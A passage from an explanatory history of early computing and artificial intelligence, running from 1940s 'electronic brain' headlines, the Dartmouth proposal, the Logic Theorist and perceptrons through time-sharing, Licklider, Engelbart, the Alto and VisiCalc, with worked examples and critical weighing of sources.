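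| Input to C1 | 1010, 0001 | C1 receives 01, the first number |
| Input to C2 | 1011, 0001 | C2 receives 10, the second number |
| C5 to output | 1111, 1110 | The result, 11, lights both lamps |

Berkeley thought machines could not yet do everything a mind can. No machine of 1949 could think intuitively, make bright guesses, work out all its own instructions or interpret a complex situation around it, though a fox could do all of these. He expected machines to do most of them in time.

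He forecast machines that would translate, type from handwriting and write down speech. He imagined a "weather brain" that would produce a national forecast in half an hour, and a pocket device that people would talk to. His "psychological trainer" would show films to a patient and take answers through buttons marked "Yes", "No" or "It depends". It would follow a physician's program to choose what to show next, and would return to any subject on which the answers were inconsistent.

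### "Thinks Faster than Einstein"

Newspapers had started calling computers brains three years earlier. At the public demonstration of ENIAC in February 1946, the mathematician Arthur Burks had the machine add 5,000 numbers, and it finished before the reporters had looked up. *ENIAC: The Press Conference That Shook the World* (Martin, 1995) studied the headlines that followed in 43 newspaper articles preserved among the papers of a later lawsuit. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein", while the New York Post was slightly more cautious, with "It Won't Mind the Baby - Yet".

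Not every newspaper wrote this way. Of the three dozen headlines from 1946 that Martin lists, ten contain the word "brain" (one of them in "brain child"). She puts eleven in a separate group for headlines that describe ENIAC as a calculator or computer, including the New York Times's "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering".

ENIAC's builders disliked the comparison to thinking, as Hartree did in Britain. John Mauchly told the Baltimore Sun that the machine freed scientists from long calculations and did not replace original thought. When a high school student wrote to ask about solving an algebra problem, he replied that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra", so the country would need more people trained in mathematics.

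Martin believes that the headlines of 1946 shaped opinion for decades. Surveys in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 all found a significant number of people who saw computers as awesome thinking machines. The surveys are good evidence that much of the public never gave up the idea, but they do little to show that the headlines were the cause, since people had heard plenty about computers in between. Natale and Ballatore's *Imagining the thinking machine* (2020) connects the myth with the rise of artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the early 1970s. The language changed mainly among people who sold or studied computers.

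### What did IBM tell its customers?

The giant brain was an awkward image for a company selling computers to offices. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, an engineer installs a computer in a television network's research department, and it dismisses the whole staff, as well as the head of the network and the engineer. The film was based on a Broadway play by William Marchant. According to Mangrum's *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?*, the computer in the play threatens white-collar work, which matched a worry of both Watsons, the father and son who ran IBM.

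Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s about the fear of computers, which the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives in 2000. Yood says the industry launched a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs. In a 1961 government study of 20 companies, only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by large computers lost their jobs, which gave the industry some support. Yood adds that some companies moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women on staff.

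According to a popular story, told in Rozek's (2014) magazine column *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, talk of artificial intelligence in 1956 frightened customers so badly that orders for the IBM 701 dried up. In this account, IBM then suspended its AI research and sent out salesmen to say that "computers can only do what we program them to do".

This is weak evidence. Rozek names no document or witness. The column says the 1956 conference announced that machines would do any human work within 20 years, but Herbert Simon published that prediction in 1965. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a column by Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, says that IBM sold the 701 almost entirely to government agencies and defence contractors. These buyers were not office managers afraid for their own jobs. IBM also continued to employ Samuel, who published his work on checkers in 1959.

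The names IBM chose are better evidence. Barber (1954) watched an IBM 701 translate a Russian sentence in seven seconds and told Daily Mail readers about "the world's greatest electronic brain". He added that its official name was the "IBM 701 electronic data processing machine". In a talk on artificial intelligence as a brand, Haigh explains that "electronic data processing" let IBM present computers and its older punched-card equipment as one line of business, so IBM may not have chosen the name to reassure the public.

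Samuel did say something close to the supposed slogan. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune article, Burck (1964) reports that Samuel still held the view he had defended against Wiener, that a machine can do nothing until people have shown it how. Samuel was by then a consultant to IBM's director of research. IBM probably wanted customers to think of its computers as obedient office equipment, but the story that its sales force had a prepared sentence needs a document to support it.

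### The Dartmouth proposal

In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, wrote a proposal for a summer research project on "artificial intelligence", the first known use of the term. His co-authors were Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, who had led the design of the 701 at IBM. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, and it granted $7,500. They listed seven topics:

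1. automatic computers and how to program them
2. how a computer could use language
3. networks of artificial neurons
4. how to measure the size of a calculation
5. self-improvement
6. forming abstractions
7. randomness and creativity.

The project rested on the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. This combines two claims. The first is that a machine can carry out any precise description, which Turing's universal machine and the theorems of McCulloch and Pitts gave good reason to believe. The second is that such descriptions exist and people can find them. Von Neumann had doubted the second claim in 1948, when he suggested that the simplest description of how people recognise a triangle might be the wiring of the brain itself.

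The name was new, but most of the topics were not. Shannon and McCarthy were already editing a collection of papers on automata that covered much of the same ground, and the artificial neurons came from cybernetics. Long afterwards, in a recollection Haigh quotes, McCarthy said that one of the reasons for the name was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", because he did not want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him.

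About twenty people attended the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, most of them briefly. Two of them, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, brought a working program.

### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

Simon had told his students in January 1956, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." At that point the program, the Logic Theorist, ran only on paper. Clifford Shaw, a RAND programmer, then fitted it into the small memory of RAND's computer. The program's task was to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic.

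The program worked backwards from the theorem it wanted. It had three main methods:

- Substitution: take a known theorem and replace its letters until it matches the goal.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem "if A then B" and try to prove A.
- Chaining: to prove "if A then C", find a known theorem "if A then B" and try to prove "if B then C".

One early theorem says that if a statement implies its own falsehood, it is false. With → for "if … then", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", this is

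(*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p*.

One of the axioms is (*a* ∨ *a*) → *a*. Putting ¬*p* in place of *a* gives

(¬*p* ∨ ¬*p*) → ¬*p*.

*Principia* defines "*x* → *y*" as "¬*x* ∨ *y*", so the part in brackets is another way of writing *p* → ¬*p*. Replacing it turns the axiom into the theorem.

Longer proofs need detachment and chaining, each of which turns one problem into several, so the possibilities form a tree. If every problem leads to ten others, there are 10,000 paths of four steps. The Logic Theorist reduced the number of paths with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but don't guarantee a proof. For example, it might try only known theorems that resembled the goal. If the heuristics leave three possibilities at each step, 81 paths remain, but the program may have discarded the one that leads to the proof.

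By its creators' count, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia*. Burck reports that at least one of its proofs was shorter and more elegant than the original. Newell and Simon extended the same techniques to other kinds of problem in the General Problem Solver, but the results were disappointing. Later theorem provers were far more capable than the Logic Theorist, and their designers did not claim to be copying human thought.

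### Was artificial intelligence a retreat?

Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that artificial intelligence began as a retreat from the claim that every digital computer thinks. Berkeley had made that claim on the grounds that switches and nerve cells did the same kind of work. The founders of the new field counted as thinking only activities that were hard to program, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. Simon, who had first learned about computers from Berkeley's book, believed that a machine was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it calculated a payroll.

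Under the stricter standard, a task stopped counting as intelligence once ordinary programming could handle it, and chess is the best-known example. Whether a method counted as artificial intelligence also depended on who developed it. In 1968 three researchers published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, for a robot named Shakey. It became part of artificial intelligence, but Edsger Dijkstra's earlier and closely related method did not, because he had no connection with the field.

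Haigh is right that the meaning of "thinking machine" narrowed, but most people had never accepted the broad meaning, so "retreat" is misleading. The War Department denied in 1946 that ENIAC could think creatively, and von Neumann avoided calling computers brains. Turing was already asking for more than calculation in 1947, two years before Berkeley's book came out.

The founders of artificial intelligence claimed less than Berkeley about the computers they had, but much more about the ones they hoped to build. Two lamps and a few relays were enough to satisfy Berkeley's claim. The Dartmouth proposal's conjecture covered every feature of intelligence, and in 1960 Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to replace people in any function in an organisation.

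### Why cybernetics faded

Cybernetics was already weakening when McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" instead. Wiener and von Neumann had both left the Macy conferences by 1951, and Malapi-Nelson considers the original movement dead by 1954.

A common explanation for the decline of cybernetics is that military sponsors moved their funds to symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols, rules and search. Malapi-Nelson objects that cybernetics had collapsed before the supposed competition began. Some funding also continued. In 1958 the physicist Heinz von Foerster started the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, where Ashby also worked, and the military paid for most of it. The laboratory closed in the 1970s, after funds ran short and von Foerster retired.

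Another explanation is Wiener's personal break with McCulloch, Pitts and their circle in 1951. According to Malapi-Nelson, Wiener's wife disliked McCulloch's free way of life and told Wiener, who was severely depressed, that young men in the group had seduced their daughter while she was staying at McCulloch's house. Malapi-Nelson treats the story as malicious, and Wiener did not look into it. The break separated the field's most famous member from the chairman of its conferences, which must have harmed the field. But it does not explain why the Ratio Club also faded, or why nobody took Wiener's place.

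The field's breadth and public image also hurt it. Specialists had to give up precise terms to talk to everyone else, and some never went back to using them. Wiener tried hard to calm expectations, as Shannon later did in "The Bandwagon". Wiener also came under suspicion in the United States during the Cold War because he refused military work and had contacts with Soviet scientists, who took a keen interest in cybernetics. Nobody has measured how much any of this harmed the field.

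Malapi-Nelson's explanation is that cybernetics failed as a theory, partly because von Neumann exposed the limits of McCulloch and Pitts's networks. But artificial neural networks later succeeded, so von Neumann's criticism cannot have been fatal to the idea.

The historian Ronald Kline dates the decline of cybernetics later than Malapi-Nelson does. *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) follows the enthusiasm for cybernetics and information theory for about twenty years after 1950. Its subtitle, *Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, refers to the vocabulary that outlasted that enthusiasm. Word counts from Google's digitised books, which Haigh reproduces, are consistent with Kline's dating. Use of "cybernetics" declined sharply in the 1970s, so the word must still have been fairly common before then. Malapi-Nelson's date fits the original group better than it fits the wider public, for whom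 Kline's is more suitable.

The growth of computer science departments best explains why the name "artificial intelligence" lasted. McCarthy and Minsky founded a laboratory at MIT in 1958, and McCarthy later started another at Stanford. In 1965, Newell and Simon helped establish the computer science department at what became Carnegie Mellon University, and Stanford founded its own the same year. All four men won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in its first ten years. A student could take a degree in their subject and then get a job teaching it. Cybernetics had no comparable departments, and Newell recalled that people who worked on continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering.

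### What a perceptron cannot learn

The founders of artificial intelligence also separated their field from connectionism, which seeks intelligence in networks of simple units with changeable connections. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, was its best-known advocate in the late 1950s. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* describes his Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine funded by the United States military. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 weights that training strengthened or weakened, and eight outputs.

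A perceptron with two inputs shows how this works. Each input is 1 (active) or 0. The unit multiplies the inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and fires if the total is greater than a threshold *t*. If it fails to fire when it should, the trainer adds 1 to the weight of every active input, and if it fires when it shouldn't, the trainer subtracts 1 from those weights. Suppose that *t* is ½, both weights start at 0, and the unit should learn to fire when at least one input is active. When only the first input is active, the unit fails to fire, so the trainer raises *w*₁ to 1. The same happens with the second input alone, so *w*₂ also becomes 1, and the unit then gets all four cases right.

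Now suppose that it should fire when exactly one input is active.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Should it fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

The second and third conditions together require *w*₁ + *w*₂ to be greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so the last condition cannot hold and no training will find suitable weights.

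Minsky and Seymour Papert proved results of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The limitation applies to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A second layer of units overcomes it, as von Neumann's adder had already shown. But networks with a middle layer were hard to train, because it is not obvious which weights caused a wrong answer.

Neural networks were losing ground before the book appeared, though many people regarded it as the end of the approach. In 1964, Burck was already describing writing programs to solve particular problems as the more productive route. He also repeated an estimate that an artificial brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The other numbers in his article, ten billion cells with about 100 connections each, give only $10.5 billion. Haigh mentions a citation study in which connectionist work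 was prominent until the early 1960s and much less so in the 1970s and 1980s. By then it had vanished from artificial intelligence textbooks.

Research continued elsewhere, mostly in engineering and psychology, often under the name of pattern recognition. In a 1986 paper in Nature, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented an answer to the training problem. Their method, back-propagation, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error in the output, then adjusts every weight a little. Ten years later, banks were using neural networks from Bell Labs to read the figures on cheques. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, when much larger ones became the main approach to AI, and today's leading AI systems are all neural networks.

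### Growth in the 1970s

Histories of artificial intelligence often describe a "winter" in the mid-1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill attacked the field's larger ambitions in a report for a British research council. At about the same time, Congress restricted ARPA, the American military's research agency, to work with a direct military purpose.

Haigh looked for evidence of this AI winter in the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group for artificial intelligence. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Between 1973 and 1978 it grew by about 23 per cent a year, faster than before Lighthill's report. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. References to artificial intelligence in books also rose throughout the 1970s.

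Haigh's membership figures rule out a general collapse, but they measure interest rather than funding. A few laboratories received most of ARPA's funds, and they could have lost money while the subject spread to many other universities. People from those laboratories also wrote most of the memoirs, which may explain why the AI winter gets so much attention.

### A marketing term?

Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase was a marketing term from its first use. In her account, McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover their various problems, appeal to a sponsor and set the group apart from Wiener. She thinks the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People now use it for protein structure prediction, chess, translation, face matching and much else. She says the shared name makes separate, purpose-built systems look like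 a single thing that learns flexibly.

The history gives her some support. Berkeley's proposed machine for transcribing speech would have used spelling rules. In the 1970s a group at IBM got better results by calculating which words tend to follow which. ARPA counted its own speech research as artificial intelligence, but IBM did not use the label for this work. The field of artificial intelligence also kept its name when it dropped neural networks and when it later came to depend on them.

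Haigh calls artificial intelligence a brand too, but not as an insult, since every discipline is in some sense a brand. Bender herself accepts that the term names a research field, with conferences going back to 1969. The term can attract money and still describe a real field. Its researchers work on very different problems, but so do chemists and historians.

Bender also complains that the Dartmouth proposal avoided having to support its main assumption by calling it a conjecture. But the word made clear to the sponsor that the claim was unproved, and the project was proposed to find out how far it held. Her point about separate systems is sound for protein prediction and face matching but weaker for language, because a single large language model can now translate a letter, write a program and explain a joke.

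Those models also make the conjecture look less important than it did in 1955. The hope then was that people would describe intelligence precisely and then program a machine to match the description. Nobody has written such a description of how to hold a conversation. Developers instead train a network on examples, which produces billions of weights that a computer can follow exactly but the developers only partly understand.

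## How did the computer become a personal tool?

While artificial intelligence was becoming a field, most people who needed a computer never touched one. They handed punched cards to an operator and came back hours later for the results. By 1980 a shopkeeper could put a computer on a desk and get an answer in seconds. That change required cheaper machines and people who wanted to work with a computer directly, and some of the first of those people were trying to build thinking machines.

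### Data processing in batches

Businesses in the 1950s used computers for data processing, the regular handling of payrolls, bills, stock lists and other records. *Interactive Computing*, an essay on the origins of the personal computer, describes how users brought a program and its data on punched cards, operators fed the cards through in batches, and the users later collected the results. IBM, which dominated the market by the early 1960s, leased its machines by the month and expected each customer to employ a separate staff to run them.

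Batch processing suited a payroll, because the same program ran every week, but it was much worse for research. John McCarthy explained why in *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (1959), a memo to the director of MIT's computation centre. Most users there wrote their own programs, and once a program worked, a single run solved the problem, so they spent nearly all their time finding mistakes. An average test run took three minutes, but users waited between 3 and 36 hours for it.

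Making programmers wait saved money. They had once sat at the machine and stepped through their programs, which McCarthy admitted wasted even more computer time than batch processing did.

A few people at MIT could still work the old way, thanks to the air-defence system SAGE. In 1955 and 1956 Wesley Clark and Ken Olsen oversaw the building of the TX-0, a small computer meant to prove that transistors could replace vacuum tubes in a future SAGE machine. Once it had done so, nobody needed it, and Clark let people sit down and use it. One of them was J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist working on how SAGE's operators dealt with their computers.

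### Where Licklider's time went

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider tried to record what he did during his working hours. He had looked for a study of how scientists spend their time and found none, so he served as his own subject. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on "getting into a position to think". He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but saw what they meant as soon as they were done. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Because each had measured the noise differently, it took several hours to convert the figures before he could read the answer from them in a few seconds.

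If Licklider worked 40 hours a week and spent 85 per cent of that time preparing to think, he had 6 hours left for thinking. A machine that halved the 34 hours of preparation would let him finish the same work in 23 hours, and one that removed it entirely would make him almost seven times as productive. The 85 per cent figure comes only from Licklider's records of his own work, and he found that keeping records was the main thing he did. He acknowledged that the sample was inadequate. It is enough to show that a scientist could lose most of a day to clerical work, but not that scientists generally did.

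Licklider was troubled that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they needed. He proposed a partnership in which the computer would take over that work.

| People | Computers |
|---|---|
| Set the goals and ask the questions | Answer questions and look things up |
| Form hypotheses | Turn hypotheses into models and test them on data |
| Judge the results | Plot graphs, run simulations and show what follows |
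| Deal with very unlikely events | Do the routine work between decisions |

Such a partnership has to be fast. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives twenty feet of printed numbers, long after the battle is over. The person and the computer also need a common language. People usually give each other goals, but programmers had to give computers every step. To illustrate working toward a goal, Licklider paraphrased Wiener, writing that travellers from Boston to Los Angeles keep reducing the amount by which they "are not yet in the smog". He saw two ways to let computers work from goals. Researchers could write programs that solved problems on their own, or a person could call up ready-made pieces of program by name as the work went along. He thought the second way was simpler but had been neglected.

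Licklider proposed the partnership for the period before machines could do most thinking on their own. He thought it quite possible that they would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work, and he conceded that they would dominate in the distant future, partly to avoid an argument with enthusiasts. A study group for the Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", but expected those years to be the most creative in the history of thought.

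### Sharing one machine

A large computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person typed. Time-sharing solves this by dividing the computer's time among many users so that each seems to have it to themselves. Suppose that a user types a command every 20 seconds and that each command needs half a second of computing. One user keeps the machine busy 2.5 per cent of the time, and thirty users 75 per cent. If somebody's program needs ten minutes, the system runs it for a fraction of a second, sets it aside, serves the others and comes back to it.

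McCarthy's memo proposed cutting the computer's response time to about one second for some purposes. He used programmers' habits to show how much work batch processing wasted. In a three-minute test, the computer carried out about 7 million instructions. If the program had 500 instructions, each ran an average of 14,000 times, though ten times would usually be enough to find the mistake. Most of the effort went into translating the program, reading cards and tape, and printing the contents of the memory. A programmer might read only 20 of the 1,000 numbers printed, but could not know beforehand which 20. Asking for them one at a time would have taken 20 runs and at least 60 hours in batches, but only minutes at a keyboard. McCarthy guessed that people would get programs working about five times as fast with the new system.

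Most of the users' programs would be faulty, so the system also had to keep running when they failed. It needed a timer to interrupt a program stuck in a loop and a way to stop one program from overwriting another.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy said he had wanted time-sharing "for AI purposes". A researcher needs to sit at a terminal, watch an intelligent program work and improve it. The memo hardly mentions this. It names the Artificial Intelligence Group once, as the developer of the programming language LISP, and otherwise bases its case on the needs of ordinary programmers. The two accounts are consistent if McCarthy wanted the system for his own research and argued for it on grounds that would persuade the whole university. In *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983), he recalled that when the director asked him to hand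 the project to a colleague, he did so because artificial intelligence was his main interest.

Fernando Corbató's group at MIT built the time-sharing system that lasted. The IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011) dates its first demonstration to November 1961, but McCarthy remembered it happening in 1962. McCarthy also explained his ideas to Licklider at the consulting firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, and directed work on a smaller system there. When MIT's president suggested surveying the demand for time-sharing, McCarthy thought this was like asking ditch diggers whether they needed steam shovels. McCarthy left for Stanford in 1962.

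Time-sharing reached a much wider public through Dartmouth College. At McCarthy's suggestion, the mathematicians John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz planned a shared computer that any student could use, like a library with open shelves. They also designed a simpler programming language, BASIC. In FORTRAN, a language scientists used, the instruction to count from 1 to 10 in steps of 2 was "DO 100, I = 1, 10, 2"; in BASIC it was "FOR I = 1 TO 10 STEP 2". By 1971 the Dartmouth system served fifty schools and colleges and 13,000 people.

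### Ashby's amplifier

Ross Ashby, who had built the homeostat, had a more ambitious aim than quick answers. In 1956 he described an "intelligence amplifier" in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Shannon and McCarthy. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) explains that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, as a person doing a crossword selects one word from all the arrangements of letters. If intelligence is the power to select well, anything that amplifies selection also amplifies intelligence.

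An amplifier gives out more than it takes in by drawing on another supply. A crane driver's hand, for example, controls a coal-burning engine that does the lifting. Ashby applied this idea to a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, or one bit, so a year requires 36,500 bits of selection. If someone can build a thermostat with 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat will then make the year's corrections. The owner's selection has been amplified 36.5 times, and the extra information has come from the water, whose temperature the thermostat measures.

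Ashby proposed using chance to solve problems with unknown answers. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* quotes his remark that any random sequence, if it is long enough, "will contain all the answers". According to Krippendorff, writing for the Principia Cybernetica Web, the amplifier has one part that generates possibilities and another that tests them against a criterion supplied from outside. It stops when a possibility passes. Suppose a person wants to know which two whole numbers above 1 multiply to 8,051. The person can supply that test without knowing the answer. The smaller number must lie between 2 and 89. A machine that picks one of those 88 numbers at random each time will take 88 tries on average to find 83, which multiplied by 97 gives 8,051.

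The trouble is that if the smaller number could be anything up to ten billion, the machine would need about ten billion tries. Ashby answered that one can search by groups. To find a single atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in his estimate of the visible universe, one can ask which half contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. At one question a second, this takes just over four minutes. But somebody must be able to answer the questions, and in the multiplication problem, trying one number gives no hint about which half of the others to search. Ashby recognised that the fast method works when a problem splits into parts that one can settle separately, a condition that had also limited the homeostat.

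Ashby hoped that people could use such machines to build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" for society's ills. A person would choose the criterion and build the machine, and the machine would find the answer. This plan is close to artificial intelligence, although he reached it from cybernetics.

### What Engelbart changed

In 1959, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, began planning research on computer aids for thinking, with Air Force support. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) credits Ashby with the term "intelligence amplifier". Engelbart's colleagues had suggested the term as a joke, and he rejected it at first because he did not expect to make people cleverer. He only wanted to help them apply the intelligence they already had to harder problems.

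Engelbart changed his mind after asking where a computer's intelligence comes from. A programmer can break a complicated program into simpler statements, and those into basic commands. An engineer can trace the commands to adders, the adders to switching circuits and the circuits to transistors. None of the parts is intelligent, so he concluded that the intelligence comes from their organisation. He thought the same must be true of nerve cells, and of a person working with tools.

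In Engelbart's account, intelligence increases in a whole system made up of a person, the person's tools, language and methods, and the training that makes them second nature. Engelbart tested one part of this by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, larger and less precise, and soon tired the hand. He argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and reasoned less on paper, even if its people had brains like ours.

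Douglas Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-shaped reader that copied any line the writer passed it over. Writers could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. Because redrafting would be easy, they would start to compose differently and could manage more complicated arguments. He expected these new habits to help them more than the easier redrafting itself.

Engelbart's main change was to keep the person involved throughout the work. The owner of Ashby's thermostat makes a few choices and then leaves it to run, while Engelbart's writer keeps making choices, with the computer's help, until the work is finished. The contrast is only partial, because Ashby also compared the user of an amplifier to a workman with power tools. Engelbart also gave up Ashby's measurement in bits. He admitted that no existing theory could evaluate such a system, which made his claim harder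 to test, and he proposed experiments. He listed the digital computer as "a tool for the personal use of an individual" among the more radical innovations worth trying.

ARPA, the military's research agency, supported Engelbart's work for twelve years from 1963, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute. Licklider was directing ARPA's computer research when the support began. On 9 December 1968 Engelbart showed the results at a conference in San Francisco. For 90 minutes he sat at a console on stage and used a computer 30 miles away, while colleagues at the laboratory joined him by video. He edited text, followed links between documents and pointed at the screen with a mouse, which the public had not seen before. The institute's page *Doug's Great Demo* puts the audience at about 2,000, while its page *The Demo* puts it at about 1,000.

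Engelbart's users shared their computer, as McCarthy's did. Each could work on it personally, but nobody had one of their own.

### The Alto and the Dynabook

Alan Kay, a young computer scientist in the audience, later compared Engelbart to Moses opening the Red Sea. By 1972 Kay was at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where he designed the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer on which children could write, draw, make music and program. The design stayed on paper because nobody could build it with the parts available at the time.

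PARC built an interim substitute for the Dynabook, the Alto, which fitted under a desk. Lampson wrote in his memo *Why Alto* (19 December 1972) that the original motivation for the machine came from Kay, who needed 15 to 20 "interim Dynabooks" for his research on education. *Alto*, by its designers Thacker, McCreight and colleagues, describes the machine as an experiment to find out whether a small, cheap computer could replace the facilities of much larger shared ones. McCarthy had turned to time-sharing because a computer cost too much for one person, but the Alto's designers expected that to change.

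The Computer History Museum's *Xerox Alto* reports that the first Alto cost Xerox $12,000 and might have sold for $40,000. It gave one person a mouse, drawing programs, electronic mail, a network, and a screen that showed a page as it would print. Xerox used the machines mainly for its own research.

### The Altair and the spreadsheet

Smaller computers were already spreading by another route. Ken Olsen, who had worked on the TX-0, founded the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1957. DEC sold its computers mostly to scientists and engineers, who wrote their own programs and ran the machines themselves. The PDP-8, introduced in 1965, cost $18,000, and DEC sold about 50,000 of them over fifteen years.

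| Year | Machine | Price | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | DEC PDP-1 | $120,000 | Research; later, early computer games |
| 1965 | DEC PDP-8 | $18,000 | Laboratories, factories, teaching |
| 1973 | Xerox Alto | $12,000 to build | Documents, drawing and mail inside Xerox |
| 1975 | Altair 8800 | Under $400 as a kit | Hobby programming |
| 1977 | Apple II | $1,298 | Games and schools; from 1979, spreadsheets |
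| 1981 | IBM Personal Computer | $1,565 | Office work |

The prices are not adjusted for inflation and are for very different products. The Altair, which appeared on the cover of Popular Electronics in January 1975, had 256 bytes of memory and no screen or keyboard. Its owner entered a program by flipping switches and read the result from a row of lights. Ed Roberts, an Air Force veteran in Albuquerque, could sell it so cheaply because it used a microprocessor, which puts a computer's whole processing unit on one chip. Thousands of people ordered one, and Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of BASIC for it.

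The spreadsheet gave people who had no interest in computers a reason to buy one. Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc for the Apple II in 1979, for about $100. Each cell of a grid holds a number or a formula that refers to other cells. When the user changes a number, the program recalculates everything that depends on it. A baker, for instance, could enter

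profit = loaves sold × (price − cost) − rent

and then see what happens if a higher price drives some customers away.

| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a loaf | $2.00 | $2.10 |
| Cost of a loaf | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Loaves sold in a day | 200 | 190 |
| Rent for the day | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $40 | $54 |

The baker sets the goal and guesses how customers will react, the computer does the arithmetic, and the baker judges the answer. This is almost exactly Licklider's division of labour, though he had not expected it in business. He thought companies moved slowly enough to leave the computer to specialists, and that a company president would use one only as a hobby.

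### Had the aim become smaller?

Research on personal computing and on thinking machines went on at the same time, and ARPA funded both. Personal computing can be read as what remained after people gave up on thinking machines, since a spreadsheet is a smaller ambition than Turing's child machine, but it is hard to find anyone who gave up one for the other. McCarthy worked on artificial intelligence for the rest of his career. Engelbart had never set out to build a thinking machine, and Licklider expected that others would. Nor can the personal computer have come from a narrowing of business computing's ambitions, since IBM was already selling machines for payroll and stock control in the 1950s.

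The AI laboratories also helped to build interactive computing. According to Communications of the ACM, early AI contributed most to computing through infrastructure, including LISP and time-sharing, rather than through the imitation of thought. AI researchers needed large machines and had to try out programs whose behaviour they could not predict, so the delays affected them more than most users. At Stanford, McCarthy organised what he called the first time-sharing system based on display terminals.

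Time-sharing influenced both the Altair's software and the spreadsheet. McCarthy suggested time-sharing to Dartmouth, and General Electric copied Dartmouth's system and sold access to it by telephone. In 1968 the mothers' club of Lakeside School in Seattle paid for a terminal, on which Gates and Allen learned BASIC, the language they later adapted for the Altair. Bricklin and Frankston, who created the spreadsheet VisiCalc, had both worked on Multics, the successor to Corbató's system at MIT, and Frankston wrote VisiCalc on a Multics computer.

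The AI laboratories probably argued hardest for getting rid of the wait for the computer, but several other groups wanted this too. That is why the personal computer can't be called a product of artificial intelligence. The TX-0 came from air defence, and Clark wanted it as an instrument for science. Before Kemeny and Kurtz took up McCarthy's suggestion, they already had a small computer that students used directly.

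### Wiener, Brand and the counterculture

Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, traces a different line of influence in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). Many young radicals in the 1960s saw the computer as a tool of armies and bureaucracies, and Turner asks how it came to stand for personal freedom by the 1990s. His answer centres on Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968 and operated a camera at Engelbart's demonstration. Brand and his friends read Wiener and learned from cybernetics to see people, machines and nature as systems that exchange information and need no one in command. They passed this view on to engineers and journalists, along with the idea that small tools could free individuals.

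There is good evidence that people in the counterculture cared about computers. In 1974 Ted Nelson published *Computer Lib*, with the slogan "Computer power to the people!", and listed his attendance at Woodstock among his credentials. In Berkeley, Lee Felsenstein helped set up public terminals that worked as a notice board. The Conversation's *In 1968, computers got personal* suggests that Engelbart's demonstration became famous because of the mood that year, when politicians were warning about government databases and he showed a computer that served the person using it. It also calls Engelbart's own vision conventionally corporate.

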